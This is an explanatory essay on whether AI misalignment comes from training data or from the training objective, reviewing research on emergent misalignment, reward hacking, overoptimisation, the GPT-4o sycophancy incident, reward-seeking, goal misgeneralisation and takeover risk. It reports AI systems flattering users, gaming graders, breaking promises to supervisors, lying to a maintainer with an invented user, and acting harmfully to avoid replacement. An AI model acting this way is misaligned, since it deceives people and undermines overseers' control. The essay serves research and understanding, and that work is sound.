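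After the extra training, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how widespread the problem was, since people tend to select questions that produce the effect. Without the extra training, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. With it, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the team asked it for code. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reuses 56 of the questions, has GPT-4o score each answer for alignment, and counts answers that score below 30 as misaligned.

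Evans (2025), in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, describes three controls that make the experiment much more informative. A model trained on secure code showed no misalignment. A model trained to comply with harmful requests behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most of them. In the third control, users in the training data asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as teaching a class about security. The assistant's answers still contained the vulnerable code, but the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports that insecure code in an educational setting did not produce the effect.

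That third control shows a difficulty in sorting training data into good and bad. Only the request differed, and that changed what the code implied about whoever supplied it. Someone cleaning the data could not tell the harmful data set from the harmless one by looking only at the code.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Evans tentatively suggests that an honest assistant would be unlikely to write such code, while a malicious one might well write it, so each training step shifts the assistant slightly towards malice. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the odds start at 10,000 to 1 in favour of the assistant being a helpful character rather than a malicious one. Suppose the helpful character leaves an unmentioned hole in its code 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after three examples the malicious character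 is about twelve times as likely as the helpful one. If the user asked for the hole, both characters supply it equally often, so the multiplier is 1 and all 6,000 examples leave the odds unchanged.

This calculation simplifies training. In the experiments, bad answers became more common gradually and stayed in the minority. The calculation also doesn't explain why the model did not become malicious only about code. Evans's answer is that every example showed bad behaviour, so nothing in the training pushed the assistant to stay good elsewhere. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, he added that a character who is wicked only about Python would be very strange and would hardly appear in the pretraining text. He also said that nobody has a full explanation, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark published in November, still treats the question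 as open.

Other kinds of bad data have the same effect, often more strongly. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports, and Quanta Magazine reports that the models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. Quanta compares this with the 5.9% for code, but the 40% may come from a shorter list of questions, in which case the fairer comparison is with 20%. A later replication, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), found that training the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

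Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the work at OpenAI with wrong answers in eight fields, from health and personal finance to car maintenance. Every data set caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than absurd ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model fine-tuned on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

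Wang and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into separate features, and found ten features that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest one responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o begin to misbehave, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models reduced the misbehaviour. On this account, pretraining had already taught the model many characters, and the fine-tuning made an unpleasant one more likely to appear.

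The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment varies. Using data sets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but three quarters of the code had to be bad before they saw it there. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six smaller models, each fine-tuned on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one became clearly misaligned, at 18%. Diluting the bad data can also hide the problem. Evans told Qureshi about a data set of recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained something poisonous. The model trained on it gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but when asked how to make money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

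Evans's team has even produced a malign character from individually harmless examples. They fine-tuned a model on 90 personal facts, such as a favourite composer. Each fact fits many people, but together they fit Adolf Hitler, and the model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views. A filter that checks examples one at a time would have let all 90 through.

These results both strengthen and complicate the case against the data. The training algorithm stayed the same in the main experiment, so the change of data made the difference. But the argument from imitation predicts only the insecure code, not the antifreeze, which the model inferred. Wang and colleagues got a similar effect without bad examples, by rewarding a model for wrong answers. When they used ordinary data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was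 slightly misaligned to begin with, so the effect may be less common in practice than the laboratory results suggest.

### Stories about machines

If fine-tuning can call up characters from pretraining, it matters which characters the pretraining data contains. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that a model trained to predict writing about how powerful AIs will probably have bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. He calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. Such writing includes science fiction, AI safety papers and blog posts like his own. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also suggests that stories of AI rebellion could lead models to rebel.

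Turner came to suspect this partly because real misbehaviour closely matches what people had predicted online. He concedes that the predictions may simply have been right, or that researchers may find only the misbehaviour they expect. The best evidence from a commercial model is in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, quoted by Transformer, which says that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training. Anthropic thought the model had probably learned this persona from transcripts of the company's published research on deception, and had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour. Even so, Turner told Transformer that the hypothesis was "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

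Some critics doubt that the stories matter much in the long run. In the discussion of Turner's post, one participant expected that a sufficiently capable AI would work out deception for itself, however clean its training text. A science-fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article argued that machines in fiction seize power because doing so helps with almost any goal, and that real machines would have the same reason. Another participant replied that any capable model will learn that deception exists, but the worry is that training on text that describes AI as deceptive makes a model more inclined to deceive.

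AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* raises a more practical objection. In one of Anthropic's experiments, training on documents about reward hacking made a model more prone to reward hacking. The group notes that this tendency dropped steeply after any post-training that addressed the model's behaviour. It concludes that the effect occurs only when the text is very prominent and little or no corrective training follows. The group has an interest in the question, since it publishes scenarios in which AI goes badly wrong, but its reading of the experiment seems fair.

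It is less clear whether corrective training removes the characters or only makes them unlikely to appear. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a small amount of the wrong data can bring them back. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) tested Turner's hypothesis by varying the pretraining text. They found that a model with extra text about well-behaved AI still became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

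Turner now warns in his post that the place to intervene is AI training, and that pessimists should keep sharing their views. He adds that self-censorship would hardly make a difference among trillions of other tokens.

### Toxic text that helped

Everything so far assumes that removing bad text improves a model, even if it is hard to say which text is bad. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested that assumption for abusive language. They pretrained Olmo-1B, a small open model, many times on the same clean web text, adding posts from 4chan that made up between 0 and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including preference tuning and steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. This table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one standard test.

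| Pretraining text | No treatment | Weak steering | Strong steering | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean only** | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| **10% from 4chan** | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model, as the argument from imitation predicts. After any of the treatments, it was the less toxic of the two. Under strong steering, it was also somewhat harder to break with automated attacks, which succeeded 38.5% of the time, against 46% for the clean model.

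Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions of internal activity, so some concepts have to share a direction. The team measures a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other concept, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means that the two lie along the same line. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, the average entanglement cannot fall below about 0.43. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and it became less entangled as the team added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the pretraining text, it probably shares its direction with harmless concepts, and suppressing it damages them too. More examples give it a clearer direction of its own. This also fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtered models were worse at recognising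 abuse.

The result has limits. Strong steering raised the 10% model's loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, whereas weak steering barely raised it. The benefit of steering was greatest at around 10% and then shrank, and Li and colleagues don't expect that figure to hold for other models. The 4chan posts did very little to improve the results of ordinary fine-tuning on good examples. Toxicity is also a fairly shallow property of language, so the experiment doesn't show that training a model on a lot of text about deceiving people would make it easier to keep honest.

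The toxic posts in Li's study came early in training, before the treatments, and were in the voices of strangers on a message board, whereas Betley's insecure code came last and was in the assistant's own voice. When Wang and colleagues added a brief further round of training on secure code, the misalignment almost disappeared, and they advise developers to prioritise checking the data used near the end of training. Evans is more cautious about such repairs. His team found that a repaired model can look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the old behaviour often comes back when a prompt resembles the data that caused it.

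## The case for blaming the objective

Pretraining pushes a model to copy its examples, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If the score is wrong, the model can learn harmful behaviour that nobody showed it. On this view, cleaning the training text won't help much, because the model produces the bad examples itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how far imitation and training by reward can diverge. Suppose a model uses a dishonest trick once in a thousand attempts. If the examples it imitates contain the trick at that rate, the best imitator will keep using it at that rate. Now suppose its developer instead trains it by reward, with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the ideal result of such training: each answer's probability is multiplied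 by e^(*sr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *s* is how strongly training pursues the score, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. If the trick scores one point more than an honest answer and *s* is 10, the odds of the trick rise about 22,000-fold, and the model uses it 96% of the time. This training cannot raise a probability that starts at zero, so the text the model learned from still limits what the reward can strengthen.

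The argument also depends on the score being wrong, and there are good reasons to expect that. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) points out that reward functions tend to mix what people want with what they believe will get it. For example, a company might reward a telephone assistant for short calls because they usually mean the problem was solved, but the assistant can also earn that reward by hanging up.

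A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a system can adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures, the only unhackable proxies are constant scores, which teach nothing, and those that rank every possible behaviour exactly as the true reward does. The theorem doesn't show that training will find a change that exploits a hackable proxy, and other unhackable proxies do exist when the system has only a limited set of behaviours. People who blame the objective therefore worry about stronger systems, which can find and carry out more behaviours and so are more likely to reach one that the proxy rewards but the designers did not intend.

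### The boat race

The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

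The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

That last detail strengthens the example. The objective was wrong by the test in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", because a perfect learner with infinite data would also have circled in the lagoon. A less capable agent might have seemed better behaved because it never found the lagoon.

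DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a bonus given on the way to the real goal to make learning easier. Such bonuses can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Under a potential-based scheme, the boat would gain points as it neared the finish and lose the same number as it moved away, so a full circle would earn nothing. That would presumably have removed the incentive to circle in the lagoon, although OpenAI did not report retraining the agent on a corrected score.

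OpenAI's proposed remedies included having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish, and adding a small amount of human feedback. Both use data to repair an objective, so the claim that data can't help is too strong. Cleaning the agent's existing experience would have achieved nothing, because it was an accurate record of a badly scored game, but new data about what people wanted might have fixed the agent's behaviour.

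### How much optimisation is too much

The quality of a chatbot's answers varies by degree, unlike the behaviour of a boat that either races or circles. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as a system optimises a proxy more strongly. Their experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, so the figures are dated, but later researchers still build on the formulas.

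The proxy in this work is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Measuring true quality would have taken far too many human judgements, so the team used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of humans to label 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from most of these comparisons. The team then selected answers that a small model scored highly, or trained another model to produce such answers, and scored the results with the large model.

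The simplest way to please a reward model is best-of-*n* selection: write *n* answers and keep the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from that of the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that true quality follows

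*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and *R* is zero for the starting model. The first part is the benefit of selection. The second is the damage, which grows with the square of the distance and so eventually wins.

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, quality has risen by 0.9 at *d* = 1. The gain peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5, falls to 1.6 by *d* = 8, and returns to zero at *d* = 10, where the selected answers are no better than the first one the model would have written. These values are only illustrative. Reaching *d* = 5 would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion answers, while the team's largest test used 60,000, which gives a *d* of about 3.2. The team had settled on the formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 answers, so applying it to the larger test was a real prediction.

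For reinforcement learning the formula is *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), and quality declines more gently. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice for best-of-*n*.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus noise, with the true score and the noise both normally distributed and equally variable. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score then selects for both quality and lucky noise, so true quality still rises, but only half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model may keep favouring length well after extra length stops helping.

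The objective here was faulty partly for lack of data, which makes it harder to blame the objective instead of the data. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. The claim about stronger optimisers also has only partial support. Optimising harder did eventually do harm, but a policy model (the one that writes the answers) with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy score and true score was about the same. The team tried only those two sizes. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the trends might not hold once models could.

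Later work has found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) looks at techniques that train directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, still declined when training went too far, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Correcting the objective for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

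Aouad and colleagues worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. With *M* comparisons and a permitted divergence of *K* from the starting model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of *K* or log *M*, whichever is smaller. A developer should therefore let *K* grow only as fast as log *M*. The team tested the dependence on *M* with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula fitted closely, though a plain logarithm did almost as well in several tests. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log *M*, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40%.

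So more data allows more optimisation, but the returns shrink quickly. Because a reward model supplied the true scores, these experiments also leave out a second gap, between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention this omission as a limitation, and cite as an example of the gap a simulated robot hand that learned to look as though it was grasping a ball.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

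That second gap caused trouble in a product used by 500 million people a week. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them into impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's written instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

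OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

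OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter account, likewise concentrates on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's longer post-mortem is more cautious. It says that each change had looked beneficial individually, and that each "may have played a part" in combination. A laboratory misses this kind of interaction when it tests one change at a time. OpenAI did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so the case against that signal rests on the judgement of engineers who knew the system well.

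OpenAI's release tests failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time but had no release test for it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small number of users and compare the results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users had responded well. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the model had just been trained to increase.

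Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. He called the ratings "data", which raises the question of whether to blame this failure on the training data rather than the objective. The ratings are a data set, and arguably a skewed one.

Suppose OpenAI had collected unlimited sincere ratings from every kind of user. A model trained on them would predict approval perfectly, and would flatter people more skilfully than before. No amount of good data would fix the problem, so the fault is in the objective, because approval in the moment was the wrong thing to score. If the ratings had misreported what users felt, or had come from an unusual minority who liked flattery, the fault would have been in the data, and a better sample would have fixed it. Some of that may have happened too. But OpenAI planned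 to fix the problem by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which changes what the score measures.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

The boat circled without any concept of a score, but a language model is trained on text about reward, graders and AI training before its reinforcement learning begins, so it can form beliefs about what a grader will score well and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The grader may be a reward model used in training, the marking scheme of a test, or a monitor on a finished product.

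Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model may hack out of narrow habit, such as always skipping the difficult tests in a programming task, without considering the grader. A reward-seeker may behave impeccably because it believes good behaviour scores well.

In one example from a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, a user asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray technical information, which showed that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

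Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to measure this tendency, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Telling the model what the grader likes is also unreliable, because models can discount claims in a prompt. The team therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks written as though the new beliefs were true.

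Suppose the documents say that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and the model begins to use more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users like them, or the documents may just have made them more familiar. To separate these explanations, the team taught one copy of the model that the grader prefers comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops, and taught a second copy the reverse. The *grader gap* is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second. If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap would be negative if the model followed the leadership's preference instead, and near zero if it followed neither.

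The team applied this to checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. The late checkpoint's choice to keep or break its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's choice did. A second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result.

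The team checked the measurement on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack had a grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A weaker reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less. The team also trained models to flatter a particular authority, and on short programming tasks the measurement identified the right authority each time.

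This is good causal evidence that beliefs about the grader affect what the model does. It is weaker evidence against any particular objective, because the team compared early and late checkpoints from one run and did not vary the quality of the score. Højmark and colleagues point out that even a perfect grader might have produced a reward-seeker, which could then go wrong in situations where nothing is grading it. In that case the scores would be sound, but the model would have inferred the wrong goal from them. The failure would also be hard to train away, since further training might only teach the model more about what graders reward.

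### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (training models on people's ratings), recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave the Hinton Lectures, hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), in Forbes Australia, reported his warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

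He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" over those three years if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview published the following week, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He said he was speaking for himself and not for the board.

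The warning about the objective, as Field summarises the lectures, is that training rewards a system for scoring highly rather than teaching it to help people, and that more complex systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent lied to him and invented a second user to support its case.

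The story fits a system that learned to finish tasks by any means, but it would also fit one that learned deceit from text. Separating these explanations would require running the same test on a model trained with a different reward. The percentages can't be used to separate them either. They are one expert's judgement, and they depend heavily on how fast he expects AI to improve and how well developers can protect their systems from theft.

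Christiano does not think a better objective would be enough. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, the interview in which Christiano gave the 10% figure, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. After that, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

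### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, who later warned about self-fulfilling misalignment, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is a signal that changes a network, and that the trained network need not pursue it. He imagined a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was mostly about rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns what the button does. Nothing in its training has strengthened the pursuit of button presses, so Turner saw no reason to expect the robot to seize the button.

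The usual answer is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal of a maze is also the only red object in it, training favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red things. He added that evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes but did not produce people who care mainly about doing so. He concluded that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and instead work on the kind of thinking that training builds.

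Christiano replied in the comments that wherever the score and the task differ, a policy of choosing whatever will be rewarded does better than a policy of completing the task, so he expected training to favour the former over time. He thought the comparison with evolution was a stronger argument than the observation that people don't simply pursue reward, because many things besides a search for reward shape human desires. He also thought Turner could not rely on incomplete exploration unless reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gave the example of training on human ratings, where a system can almost always do slightly better by working out which action people will rate highest.

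Turner's objection does little damage to the basic case for blaming the objective. The boat circled because circling scored well and training strengthened that behaviour, whether or not the boat had a high score as a goal. GPT-4o could likewise have learned to flatter users without representing their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings at all. A flawed scoring rule produces bad habits, and those are enough to do harm. The objection does threaten the further claim that a trained system will pursue its score in new situations, which is the claim behind fears of a takeover.

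Both sides have moved closer together on that claim. In a follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that models which write a test's expected outputs into their code are finding unintended solutions to a task, not pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though researchers had gradually led it towards doing so. But he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. His robot had no concept of reward when its training began, whereas a language model already has one, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward.

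One reader of the follow-up proposed a middle position, that models like o3 try to solve "the task", but their version of the task is closer to what the score measures than to what the user meant. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the wider term "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. Fitness-seeking seems to describe current models better than either pure reward-seeking or innocent habit.

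Even in particular cases, it is hard to tell whether a model has tampered with its reward or only with an input to it. One reader mentioned a model that was supposed to make a function run faster and instead rewrote the timer to report zero. That reader thought it looked like tampering with the reward, but another replied that the timer was only an input to the reward, like a camera.

Turner has said he would change his mind if, after ordinary reinforcement learning, a system chose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by deceiving whoever assigns it. The o3 results do not meet that standard, because Højmark and colleagues measured obedience to a grader's supposed preferences, not attempts to interfere with the grader.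 But the results count against Turner's original advice to set the reward-seeking hypothesis aside, since the tendency grew during the kind of training he was writing about.

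## The case that neither can be blamed alone

Two arguments count against blaming the training data or the objective alone. First, a system can learn the wrong goal even when every example and score is correct, because the wrong goal can fit them as well as the intended one. Careful inspection would then find no flaw in either. Second, the data and the objective together form a single instruction to the learning algorithm, so people can often describe the same fault as bad data or a bad objective.

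### Many goals fit the same record

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Alice wants a program to book her flights, and she trains it on flights she chose in the past. She takes off 1 point for each unit of price, 5 for each stop and 3 if the flight is at night, then picks the flight with the highest score. The program is given these three factors but not their weights, so it searches for weights that would have led to the same choices. It happens to find a set that adds 1 point for each unit of price, takes off 5 for each stop and adds 2 for a night flight.

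The first three rows of this table show one of the choices in Alice's record. The last two show an invented choice that comes up later.

| Flight | Alice's score | Program's score |
|---|---|---|
| **Price 7, nonstop, night** | −10 | 9 |
| **Price 4, one stop, night** | −12 | 1 |
| **Price 8, one stop, day** | −13 | 3 |
| **Later: price 4, nonstop, day** | −4 | 4 |
| **Later: price 9, nonstop, night** | −12 | 11 |

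Every entry in the record is true, and the program agrees with Alice on both recorded choices. Yet it will later book her an expensive night flight when a cheap daytime one is available. In both recorded choices, only one flight was nonstop, and Alice chose it because she dislikes stops. The record therefore shows very little about how she feels about prices or night flights.

Training a neural network selects one setting of its parameters out of a vast number by scoring them on the training data. If two settings score equally well, which one is selected depends on chance, such as the random numbers the parameters start from, and on the learning method's tendency to find some solutions more easily than others, which researchers call its inductive bias.

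### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and picks up a coin worth 10 points, the only way to score. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent still dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Goal misgeneralisation differs from ordinary failure, in which an agent gets stuck or dies in a new setting, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

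An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often, which can make the failure look milder than it is. *CoinRun* (2023) compares a trained agent with a program that only moves or jumps to the right at random. The random program got the coin in 55.50% of levels and the trained agent in 59.13%, and the trained agent may have done better only because it was better at dodging. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agent, it scored almost the same after they made the coin invisible.

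Langosco's team also tested what the agent had learned instead. Running to the right and running to the wall at the end would look identical in training, so they made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to them. So two parts of one agent learned different wrong things from the same training run, even though its rewards were correct.

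They then trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a larger share of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coin over just the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent go to it anywhere. A maze game needed more variety. The agent had learned to run to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been, and it kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

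In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about the shape and not the colour, and the agent could not have learned that from its training.

### Following the wrong partner

The experimenters set up the coin failure on purpose, but Shah and colleagues also describe an unplanned failure in an agent whose designers wanted it to learn from others. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with each game. It gained reward for each correct visit, lost some for each wrong one, and could see its rewards so far. In training it often shared the game with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot and remember the route.

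The team then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed the bot and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe the penalties it was collecting, and these were enough to reveal the problem. But its partner had never been wrong in training, so following the partner had always worked as well as visiting the spheres in the right order.

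Shah's team concludes that the reward was correct, since it depended only on the agent's own visits. That seems right, but training also included a side task in which the agent had to predict its partner's position. Although this task did not reward following the partner, it may have made the partner a more prominent feature.

Outside games, it is often unclear whether the feedback was correct. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that most of its training questions were harmless, so that the goal "give an informative answer" fitted them as well as "be helpful but do no harm". They also point out that OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training. If the raters therefore preferred answers like this one, the model learned what it was taught, and the fault was in the objective.

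### The same cheese, different values

Unlike the coin agent, which knew nothing before its first level, a language model has already been trained on a huge amount of text by the time its developers fine-tune it, and that text can affect which lesson it learns from fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1-8B, on different sets of invented documents that explained an assistant's taste in cheese. One set attributed this taste to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other to a fondness for American culture. Researchers call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

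Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper things when asked about art, transport or fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with both values, and the documents determined which one each copy learned.

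The team also applied the method to larger models and tested them in a scenario where an AI agent running a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and has the chance to do something harmful to prevent it. Ordinary fine-tuning on good conversations that included the assistant's reasoning reduced the rate of harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B from 68% to 48%. Training the model on documents about the intended values before fine-tuning reduced the rate to 5%.

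In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the cheese experiment on six models, with less success. They tested whether the documents and the fine-tuning together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Of the twelve differences they measured, two values per model, six were clearly above zero, one was marginal and five could have been chance. In several models, the documents changed opinions even without the cheese fine-tuning. The replication used one training run per condition where the original used four, and not all of the original data and code was available, but it suggests that the effect is unreliable.

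Their own main experiment is more informative. A model assigns crews to trading ships in an invented world, and it can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter whose rules never mention price. The team trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about clerks who follow the charter and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second took the profitable option 92% of the time.

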